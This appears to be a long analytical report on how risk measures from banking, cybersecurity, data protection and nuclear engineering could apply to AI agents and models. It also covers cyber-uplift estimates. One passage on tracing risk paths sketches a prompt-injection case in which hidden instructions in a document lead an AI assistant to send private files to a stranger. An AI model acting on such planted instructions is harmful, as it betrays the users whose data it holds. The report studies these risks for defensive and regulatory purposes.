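Many banks entered 2007 with VaR models fitted to a few quiet years. Suppose that in quiet years daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%. The 99% VaR is then a loss of 2.3%, which the bank should exceed on one day in a hundred. If the standard deviation rises to 3%, the bank will exceed the same limit on 22 days in a hundred. In August 2007, David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that his bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On a bell curve, even a move of eight standard deviations should happen less than once in the age of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that the model was wrong.

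Models of mortgage securities had a related fault. They relied on recent American data that contained no large nationwide fall in house prices, so they greatly underestimated how closely defaults in Florida and Nevada were connected. In 2009, the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second VaR from a year of heavy losses, such as 2007–08. This protects a bank against crises similar to those already in the records.

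Dimitriadis and Hoga show that the assumption about connections still matters. They tested two models' forecasts of joint losses for large US banks during the 2008 crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and the turmoil over President Trump's tariffs. One model held the correlations between share returns constant, and its forecasts were inadequate. The other let correlations change from day to day, and the tests did not reject it.

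The failure of banks' operational risk models is less famous but closer to the problem with AI. Operational risk is a bank's risk of loss from fraud, broken computer systems, human error and lawsuits. Rules published by the Basel Committee in 2004 let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for it. A model had to estimate the 99.9% quantile of yearly losses, a level that losses should exceed once in a thousand years. Banks normally needed at least five years of their own loss records, which they supplemented with other banks' losses and invented scenarios.

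Five years of data can't establish how large a once-in-a-thousand-years loss would be. As with the ten quiet years in the first section, a clean record would be almost as likely if the true risk were ten times higher. Each bank's estimate therefore depended heavily on the shape its modellers assumed for the tail, and banks with similar businesses could report very different capital needs. In 2016, the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the models because they were too complex and their results were not comparable, and it confirmed the decision in 2017. The replacement is a standard formula that depends mainly on the size of a bank's business and, for larger banks, also on average losses over the past ten years.

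The banks had more to work with than AI developers do today, including loss databases, supervisors who checked the models, and a single unit for measuring harm. A rule requiring AI developers to estimate their own thousand-year loss would probably fail in the same way. The replacement is easier to imitate, because a regulator could tie safeguards to something it can count, such as the number of users. But careful and reckless developers with the same number of users would then face the same requirements.

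### The credit formula for AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, try to rebuild bank risk management for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as moving money, editing records or running code. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they describe the work as preliminary. Their version of the credit formula is

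$$\text{expected harm} \approx \text{PHA} \times \text{SGH} \times \text{BR}.$$

PHA is the probability of a harmful action. If an agent takes $T$ steps before anyone checks its work, and each step has a chance $h$ of being harmful, then

$$\text{PHA} = 1 - (1 - h)^T.$$

With a 0.4% chance per step, twelve steps give a probability of 4.7% and twenty-four steps give 9.2%. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although they write that it more than doubles. SGH, the severity given harm, is the size of the damage multiplied by the chance that nobody detects and repairs it in time. BR, the "blast radius", is the number of records, accounts or dollars the agent can reach.

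A bank can look up how often similar borrowers defaulted, but AI agents have almost no such history, and what they have goes out of date as attackers change their methods. An attack also affects all three factors at once, since someone who hijacks an agent will make it do harm, hide the evidence and try to reach more systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service agents, attackers succeed in 3% of sessions. Multiplying the average values of the factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation is $1,775. An attack occurs in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the simulation shows the direction of the error but not its size in a real company.

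They also argue that AI harm has no equivalent of bank capital. A pound of capital offsets a pound of loss wherever the loss occurs. But an agent may leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a privacy rule in the same session, and there is no agreed way to measure these harms in a common unit. The safeguards aren't interchangeable either, because extra staff to review an agent's actions can't replace the ability to reverse them. Most importantly, a bank can replace lost money with other money, but some AI harms, such as the theft of a secret database, can't be undone.

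Irreversibility is the most persuasive argument. The lack of an exchange rate is a weaker objection, since courts and insurers routinely put prices on injuries and deaths, however crudely. Money set aside in advance could still compensate victims and give developers a reason to be careful, which is part of the case for AI insurance. But it wouldn't protect society from loss the way capital protects a bank from insolvency.

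From this, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, for example by making an agent unable to send irrevocable payments. Their proof relies on the assumption that human review cannot stop such an action. That assumption is false if a clerk must approve every payment before it is sent, and they accept that the result is then weaker. The result is best read as applying to systems in which people check an agent's work afterwards.

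Their simulation also gives a practical reason to prefer expected shortfall. As they added review and ways to undo damage, the 99% VaR fell below their limit of $2,500 per session. Expected shortfall stayed above the limit throughout, because an occasional irreversible transfer of around $80,000 kept the average of the worst cases high.

### A thousand agents with one fault

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share one fault. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. In one case, the agents use unrelated software and fail independently. In the other, they all use the same model and fail only when a fault in that model stops every agent at once.

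| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no agent fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| 99% VaR | 18 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 19 | 1,000 |
| Chance that 30 or more fail | about 1 in 5 million | 1% |

Both companies have the same average number of failures, but a manager who relied on the 99% VaR would prefer the shared model, because nothing fails on 99 days out of 100. Yet the company with the shared model has to be able to replace all its agents on the same morning, whereas the other can keep twenty spare workers and will almost never need more.

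Most real cases will fall between these two, but even a small share of common failures is enough to account for most of the tail risk. If nine-tenths of each agent's failures are independent and one-tenth come from the common fault, all 1,000 agents still fail together about one day in a thousand. The 99% expected shortfall rises from 19 to more than 110.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. Let a shared shock strike with probability $p$ and do harm $M$ to the average agent, and let $\mu$ be the average harm from the agents' separate faults. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent at confidence level $\tau$ approaches

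$$\frac{M p}{1 - \tau} + \mu,$$

provided that $p$ is no greater than $1 - \tau$. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more of them offers no protection. In the example, $M$ is one failure, $p$ and $1 - \tau$ are both 1%, and $\mu$ is zero, so in the worst 1% of cases every agent fails. In their illustrative simulation, a lone agent would need a reserve of $2,245 against its recoverable losses. In a fleet of 256, the figure falls to $153 per agent if the agents are independent, but only to $782 if they share a model.

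The mathematics is sound, and most of the conclusion follows from assuming that there is a shared shock of fixed size and probability and that all other faults are independent. Nagaraj and Lee leave open the empirical question of how often a fault in a widely used model would disable most of the systems that depend on it. A shared model also has an advantage that enters the formula only through $p$. If its developer can afford ten times as much testing, the fault may become much rarer, which would lower both the average harm and the expected shortfall but leave the worst day just as bad.

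Using several different models is the obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. Agents increasingly read each other's output, and Nagaraj and Lee show that if they defer to one another more under stress, they can go wrong together even when each uses a different model. A hijacked agent may also infect others. In the simplest version of their model, links between agents are random, and $\beta$ is the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that an infection crosses each one. If $\beta$ is below 1, an outbreak stays small. Above 1, it can reach a share $S$ of all agents, where

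$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}.$$

With ten links per agent and a 5% chance of infection across each, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. At 20%, $\beta$ is 2 and the outbreak can reach about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four unconnected groups limits each outbreak to about 20% of the total, but an attacker could start one in every group. Real agents won't be linked at random, so these figures can guide design but can't forecast an outbreak.

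### What AI could do to the financial system

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI could make a banking crisis more likely, which is a different question from how dangerous AI is in itself. The paper is an advisory report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. It starts from five familiar sources of financial crises: banks fund long loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at once, and many institutions hold the same risky assets, owe each other money, rely on a few suppliers of critical services, and borrow heavily. It then considers how various features of AI could make each of these worse.

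They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, followed by the small number of providers and the uniformity of models. If many funds use similar models, for example, they may all sell the same bonds at the same time, and the falling price then hurts everyone who borrowed to buy them. The faster this happens, the harder it is to stop. Their example of the risk of relying on a few providers is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, an ordinary software failure that disabled millions of Windows computers. Technicians had to repair each one by hand.

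The report maps channels through which trouble could spread and describes its list of AI features as speculative and incomplete. It gives no probabilities or loss estimates. Its most useful observation for measurement is that traditional stress tests do not capture model uniformity well, because they follow debts from bank to bank, and two banks that have never lent to each other may still depend on the same AI model.

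In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues judge that recalibrating existing tools, such as capital requirements and the circuit breakers that halt trading, is probably enough to keep the financial system resilient, though risks like provider concentration may need deeper changes. This is reasonable for AI in banking, where the harm appears as losses on balance sheets that supervisors already inspect. It does not apply to harms such as the poison-gas attack described in the first section.

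### Stress tests for AI

CoVaR, marginal expected shortfall and SRISK need daily market prices that reflect the harm. An AI company's share price reflects its expected profits, and may hardly move when the company's product hurts people who have no claim against it. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (INSEAD Knowledge, 2023) argues that copies of finance's "riskometers" may overlook the most important dangers, because finance has a long record of past crises and AI has none. There have been AI incidents since then, but nothing comparable to the series of banking crises behind the financial models.

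Stress tests are easier to apply to AI because they don't need a record of past disasters. The INSEAD article suggests making them compulsory for the largest technology companies. A regulator might suppose that the most widely used AI model goes offline for three days, or that a hidden flaw makes every agent that uses it send customer files to a stranger. Hospitals, banks and government offices would each report how much of their work would stop and what they could do by hand. A second round would add the effects on those who depend on them. The regulator could then estimate the damage from each scenario without having to guess how likely it is.

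To run such a test, the regulator needs to know which organisations use which models, including models hidden in software they bought. It also needs a credible scenario. Bank supervisors can base theirs on past recessions, and a regulator could base a three-day AI outage on the CrowdStrike failure. An AI model helping someone make a weapon has no such precedent, and the regulator could learn little about the victims from a list of the model's customers.

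## How data security and data protection assess risk and what carries over to AI

Data-security teams, who protect an organisation's computers and records, face people who search for weak points and change their methods when a defence works. Credit and pollution risks are different, since few borrowers default on purpose and chemicals in a river don't adapt to get past a treatment works. Data-security teams also have poor data, because many victims never notice an intrusion or don't disclose it. Anyone trying to estimate the misuse of AI has both problems. Data protection is a related field, but its purpose is to protect the people whom the records describe.

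### The cost of a breach in an average year

The simplest measure in data security is annual loss expectancy (ALE), which is the cost of one incident multiplied by the number of incidents expected in a year. Suppose a hospital group expects a theft of patient records to cost it $2 million and to happen once in 20 years. Then

$$\text{ALE} = 2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20} = 100{,}000 \text{ dollars a year}.$$

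The figure helps with budgeting. If a monitoring system costs $40,000 a year and halves the frequency of thefts, it saves $50,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. But ALE is an average, like the expected loss on a loan, and in about 19 years out of 20 the hospital loses nothing. A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the hospital may be about the frequency of thefts. If thefts could plausibly happen anywhere between once in 5 years and once in 100, the ALE lies between $400,000 and $20,000, and the monitoring system could save much more than it costs or much less.

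### FAIR

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) the most mature attempt to bring an actuary's methods to cyber risk. FAIR analysts estimate three things. Threat event frequency is how often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss. Vulnerability, as CIS's *FAIR* explains, is the percentage of those attempts that turn into losses. Loss magnitude is what a successful attempt costs. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) uses the name "susceptibility" for the second factor. The first two give the frequency of losses:

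$$\text{losses per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{vulnerability}.$$

Suppose the hospital's analysts also count smaller thefts and conclude that criminals make four serious attempts a year, of which one in twenty succeeds. The hospital should then expect 0.2 thefts a year, or one every five years.

Analysts can break the factors down further if that makes them easier to estimate. Vulnerability, for example, depends on whether an attacker's skill exceeds the strength of the defences, and FAIR expresses both in percentiles. A defence rated between 70% and 90% is expected to stop all of the bottom 70% of attackers but none of the top 10%. The FAIR Institute calls these measures abstract, and there is no ranking of the world's attackers to check them against.

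Under the Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, an industry standard for using FAIR, analysts enter ranges instead of single figures. An analyst should be 90% confident that each range contains the true value. She tests this with an exercise based on Ramsey and de Finetti's idea that a person's probabilities can be measured by the bets she prefers. She imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the true value falls in her range and winning $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. If she prefers the wheel, her range is too narrow.

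A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation of thousands of imaginary years. For each year, it draws a value for every factor from the analyst's ranges, counts the successful attacks and adds up their cost. In a simpler version without ranges, a theft costs $200,000 four times out of five and $1.7 million otherwise. Out of 10,000 simulated years, about 8,200 would pass without a theft and about 390 would include at least one of the expensive ones. The average loss is still $100,000 a year, but managers can now see a 4% chance of losing $1.7 million or more.

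*Modelling cyber risk*, an article on Risk.net, reports that critics still consider the results guesswork. Simulation doesn't solve this, because more draws can't correct a wrong input range. The better defence of FAIR is that analysts must write down their assumptions, so a colleague who doubts the one-in-twenty success rate can change it and see whether the decision changes. Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent, which can underestimate the loss, as it did in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of AI agents.

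### Severity scores

A hospital's software may contain hundreds of known flaws, and its staff have to decide which to repair first. Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on features of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet, whether doing so requires a password, and how much data the attacker could read or destroy. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which owns the system, states that the base score measures "Severity, not Risk".

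Suppose a hospital finds two software flaws. One has a CVSS score of 9.8 but is in a laboratory computer with no network connection. The other scores 6.5 but is in the web page where patients book appointments, and criminals are already exploiting it. The hospital should repair the second one first. CVSS has extra metrics for these considerations, but the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, doesn't supply them, so each organisation has to add its own. Even specialists blur the distinction between severity and risk. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the scores as showing whether flaws represent "a low to critical risk".

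An AI model's result on a test of hacking ability is comparable to a base score, and the equivalent of the extra metrics would include evidence that people are already misusing similar models.

### Data protection impact assessments

FAIR and CVSS serve the organisation that owns the computers. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, requires organisations to consider the people in their records. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. According to the British regulator's guidance, ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA*, "high risk" depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm to individuals.

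The law names three cases that always require an assessment: automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The European Data Protection Board's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), a draft published for consultation, lists further warning signs, including new technology, combined datasets and people who can't easily refuse.

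Our hospital would need a DPIA before it let an AI system predict which patients will miss appointments. In it, the hospital would describe the data and the purpose, consider whether a less intrusive method would work, list the ways patients could be harmed, and grade each for likelihood and severity. The board lets the organisation choose how to grade them and notes that scales often have two to five levels. A leak of diagnoses might be "unlikely" but "very serious". In its *Explainer* (2026) to the template, the board points out that some risks exist even if everything works as designed. For example, a patient whom the software marks as unreliable may get later appointments even if no data is stolen.

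The hospital then plans safeguards and grades the risks again. If the remaining risks are acceptable, it can go ahead. If a high risk remains, it must either drop the plan or consult the regulator before starting. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to give advice, with six more in complex cases, and can forbid the plan. The board also notes that an organisation may judge a risk unacceptable because the harm would be extremely serious, however unlikely it is.

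| | FAIR | DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose loss counts | The organisation's | That of the people whose data it uses |
| Usual unit | Money | Grades, such as "low" or "high" |
| Harm from a system working as designed | Usually left out | Included |
| Result | A range of yearly losses | A decision to proceed, consult or stop |

The two methods can assess the same event very differently. Suppose thieves copy the records of 100,000 patients, and fraud then costs each patient $50, or $5 million in total. If the hospital pays $1 million in fines and settlements and has no other costs, FAIR counts only that $1 million. The Open Group also requires that someone observe a loss before it counts, so if nobody discovers the theft, the hospital's loss under FAIR is zero.

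Grades have weaknesses too. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* reports that the telecoms company's security team found its colour-coded risk charts biased and unclear about what "red" or "high" meant. Chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million may both count as "very unlikely". Organisations also grade their own plans. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that a similar arrangement for AI could lead to "risk hacking", in which companies choose methods that make their systems look safer. Still, a grade at least keeps a patient's loss of privacy in the assessment, even though nobody has a convincing price for it.

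### Attackers who adapt

Past break-ins are a less reliable guide to future ones than past house fires are for an insurer, partly because criminals adapt to new defences. Suppose criminals send a hospital's staff 1,000 fake login pages a year and break in 20 times. The hospital then requires a code from the employee's phone as well, which would have stopped 18 of those break-ins. Based on past frequencies, it should expect two next year. But the criminals used fake login pages because that was the easiest way in at the time. They may now phone the help desk instead, posing as doctors who have lost their phones, and the hospital has no record of how often that works.

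A clean security record can mislead for a similar reason. A clinic that has never had a break-in may have good defences, or it may have held nothing worth stealing until it began testing a valuable new drug.

FAIR analysts deal with this by estimating motives. In the FAIR Institute's model, the chance that a rational attacker acts depends on what he thinks the target is worth, how much effort the attack will take and how risky it looks. So the clinic's analysts can raise their estimate when the drug trial begins, without waiting for an attack. The Open Group advises them to profile each group of attackers by its motives, skills and resources, and to analyse groups separately if they behave very differently. For example, a spy who wants the trial data won't give up as easily as a thief who can rob someone else.

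Security teams also pay testers to break in by any route they can find. Some of the forecasts they use are short-term. FIRST runs a second scoring system that estimates, every day, the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, so its modellers find out within a month how accurate their forecasts were. A ten-year forecast of attacks can't be corrected as quickly, and attackers have far more time to change their methods.

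### One attack with thousands of victims

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread to company networks around the world within hours and made their computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

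Insurers call this problem accumulation, and it is the same problem as the 1,000 AI agents with one shared fault. They invent scenarios, such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and add up what they would owe across all their policies. They also cap payouts and pass some of the extreme losses to others. In January 2023, the insurer Beazley sold a $45 million bond whose buyers lose money if a single cyber event costs Beazley more than $300 million.

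Insurers also refuse to cover some events. Merck's insurers argued that NotPetya was an act of war, which the policies excluded, but courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. In 2022, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Victims or taxpayers bear the losses that insurers exclude. The price of cyber insurance is also a poor guide to the worst cyber risks, because policies don't cover some of them. The price of AI insurance would have the same defect if insurers excluded the failure of a widely used model.

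### Who bears the loss from an AI model

A hospital that gives an AI agent access to patient records can use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) with little change. It knows which records could leak, it would have to pay if they did, and it can count attempts to trick the agent.

An AI developer could also use FAIR to estimate its loss if someone stole a model. The thieves would take only a copy, so the developer would mainly lose some of its lead over competitors. If the thieves used the model to shut down hospitals abroad, the developer would count that harm only through its effects on the developer itself, such as lawsuits and fines. The Open Group's standard assesses loss from the perspective of a stakeholder who "bears and values the loss". Many of the people a general-purpose model could harm are neither its developer nor its customers.

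A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, while the company's is at most $10 million. Even with accurate figures, a FAIR analysis would justify only a hundredth of the spending on safety that the public's loss would justify.

An analyst could measure losses to society instead of to the owner, and the FAIR Institute allows units other than money. The arithmetic would still work, but the inputs would be much harder to find. A hospital has logs of its own network, whereas nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might damage. The Open Group also tells analysts to select "reasonable, probable" scenarios and avoid speculative, highly improbable ones. This is sensible for a hospital with a limited budget, but an analyst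 who followed it for advanced AI would exclude most of the improbable, extreme outcomes before starting.

Jackson and colleagues also object that FAIR and CVSS were designed for human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. The frameworks don't account for AI systems that attack on their own, or for rapid gains in ability that make old flaws easier to exploit. Such gains could cause a sudden jump in attacks. Suppose an attack on a dental practice takes $2,000 worth of a criminal's time and has a 3% chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. His expected return is only $600, so he doesn't bother, and dentists' records show no attacks. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, every similar practice becomes a profitable target. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, so successful attacks might instead become rarer. Past attack rates aren't enough to predict which effect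 will be larger.

AI could change the number of attempted attacks, their success rate or the damage from each success. FAIR's division of risk into factors remains useful because an analyst can look for separate evidence on each of these. Nine published risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks use a similar breakdown.

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is better suited to harm that falls on third parties, since it starts with the people affected and must be completed before the system is ready. Organisations must also revisit it when the risks change, which would suit models that developers keep retraining. An AI law could copy the duty to consult a regulator when a high risk remains. It could also copy the principle that some harms are too serious to accept even if they are unlikely, but it would need to set a minimum likelihood for the principle to apply. Otherwise a regulator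 would have to ban almost every capable model, because people can imagine a catastrophic use for nearly all of them.

A DPIA also depends on a stated purpose, so a general-purpose model is hard to assess this way, just as it is with a chemical exposure scenario. The GDPR applies only to personal data, and the victims of a poison-gas attack may not appear in any database. An AI version of the DPIA would therefore need a different trigger, such as a model's dangerous capabilities. The regulator would also need specialists who could judge, in about eight weeks, whether a developer had good grounds for rating a catastrophe "unlikely".

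## Fault trees, event trees and scenario models applied to AI

Engineers use fault trees and event trees to estimate how often a plant is likely to have a disaster, even if it has never had one, from the known failure rates of its parts. Researchers have begun to adapt both methods to AI, although AI models have no list of parts with known failure rates.

### From parts to accidents

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its backup power would fail when the mains supply goes down. It has two generators, either of which can carry the load, and one switch that connects them. Backup power fails if neither generator starts or if the switch sticks. Each generator fails to start one time in 50, and the switch sticks one time in 1,000. If the faults are unrelated, then

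$$P(\text{both generators fail}) = 0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004,$$

$$P(\text{backup fails}) = 0.0004 + 0.001 - (0.0004 \times 0.001) \approx 0.0014.$$

The subtraction in the second line avoids counting twice the rare cases in which the generators and the switch all fail.

An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree, starting with an initial event and tracing what might follow. Suppose a hospital's mains supply fails once every two years, and its ventilator batteries last until power returns in nine out of ten failures.

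| Backup power | Ventilator batteries | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Once in 2 years |
| Fails | Last long enough | Once in 1,600 years |
| Fails | Run out | Once in 14,300 years |

The hospital can also use the trees to decide where to spend money. A second switch would reduce the chance of a backup failure from 0.14% to 0.04%, while a third generator would reduce it only to 0.10%, because most failures come from the switch.

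Suppose both generators draw fuel from the same tank, and dirty fuel stops them both one time in 200. This common-cause failure raises the chance of a backup failure to 0.64%, so the ventilators stop about once in 3,100 years. An engineer who left out the shared tank would underestimate the danger more than fourfold, even if every other figure were right.

### The Reactor Safety Study

According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work. His team drew event trees that began with faults such as a burst cooling pipe and followed whether electric power, emergency cooling and the containment building would each work. They used fault trees to estimate the chance that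 each system would fail. The team concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the report's summary, with 100 reactors running, an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did so, roughly once in a million years.

In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the fault and event trees in Rasmussen's reactor safety study and recommended using such methods more widely. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of allowing for common-cause failures. One such failure occurred in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire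 that burned the cables of several safety systems at once. Lewis's group also found the study's calculations very hard to follow and said its summary did not represent the full report well.

The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979 and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Its ranking of dangers therefore proved more useful than its overall risk figure, and engineers continued to use fault trees and event trees.

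Regulators seldom rely on such a total alone. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events.

### Bands instead of point estimates

Fault trees and event trees work only if engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for large language models, which people use in open-ended settings and which can give wrong answers that look right. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* contrasts AI with a power grid, where an engineer can draw the generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the figures. Nobody can divide a neural network into working parts like these, and retraining can make even an accurate failure rate out of date. Unlike grid equipment,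 an AI system may also find a way to reach its goal that its designers never considered.

The framework in that paper keeps the trees but changes how assessors identify dangers and how precisely they estimate them. Assessors work through a catalogue with four main headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. For each entry, they imagine that feature at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from success as well as from failure, since a system that plans very well but misunderstands its safety rules may do more damage than one that is bad at both.

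Assessors then trace each path from the system to the harm. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads documents from outsiders. Working forwards, an assessor might see that an attacker could hide instructions in a document, and that the assistant could store the document, later follow the instructions and send private files to a stranger. Another assessor could start from the leaked files and work back to the same weakness. Doing both makes them less likely to miss a step.

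In place of point probabilities, assessors choose from graded bands. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and harm to the environment. Likelihood also has bands, which the framework defines by odds. They are therefore less vague than grades such as "very unlikely". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

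$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{it exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Bands represent uncertainty more honestly than a figure such as 3.7%, but multiplying them produces a much wider band. Suppose an assessor puts the first probability between 10% and 100%, and each of the other two between 1% and 10%. Each band spans a factor of ten, but their product spans a factor of a thousand, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If she reports only the middle of that range, she hides most of her uncertainty.

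The framework favours breadth over depth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and then take the highest reasonable estimate. This protects against complacency, but it deliberately skews the results towards high risk. A regulator could use the results to decide what to investigate first. They would be less suitable for weighing a model's expected harm against its benefits, because the benefits would not be deliberately estimated on the high side too.

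### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, start with crimes that people already commit and ask how much AI changes each stage. Their method doesn't require anyone to examine the inner workings of an AI model. They intend it for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

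The first step is to choose scenarios, since nobody can model every attack. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a way of attacking, for example a criminal gang that breaks into small companies, locks their files and demands a ransom.

The second step is to split the scenario into quantities that someone can estimate. For cyberattacks there are four:

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

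The probability of success is itself a chain. If an attack has $n$ steps and fails as soon as one of them fails, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}).$$

Each term is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the attack got that far. An attack that reaches the fourth step has passed the first three, so an expert estimating the fourth only has to imagine that the third succeeded. SaferAI takes the names of the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics".

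In the third step, the researchers set a baseline for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI. The fourth is to pick indicators of AI ability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). In the fifth, experts estimate each quantity again for an AI system with a given score. The difference is the uplift. An invented ransomware scenario shows how the figures combine:

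| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Run a malicious program | 50% | 60% |
| Spread to other computers | 60% | 65% |
| Lock the files | 80% | 80% |
| **Whole attack succeeds** | **4.8%** | **9.4%** |
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **$120 million** | **$371 million** |

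The damage triples even though no single estimate rises by more than half. To identify what drives the increase, SaferAI compares the logarithms of the factors, which add up because the factors multiply. Here the higher chance of success accounts for 59% of the rise, and most of that comes from the first step, so keeping attackers out deserves attention first.

The sixth step replaces single figures with ranges. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, much as a FAIR analyst simulates many years. The aim is to support statements of the form "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion".

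### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. It graded attackers from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states). The last column of the table shows how each scenario's expected yearly loss compares with the baseline when attackers use the best AI of October 2025.

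| Attacker level | Attack | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deceptive emails to businesses | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
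| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift, but this doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That was a sensible way to choose what to study in detail.

The baselines came from police and government reports, security companies and the press, and one specialist reviewed each. For the indicators, the researchers looked at two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The input to the risk model was the hardest task an AI system could complete. Deceptive emails showed the largest uplift, but neither benchmark tests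 how well an AI system deceives people. That result rests on general reasoning about what such a capable system could write, not on any measurement of its writing.

Linking AI performance on puzzles to real crime requires judgement, so the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study. The study covered one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

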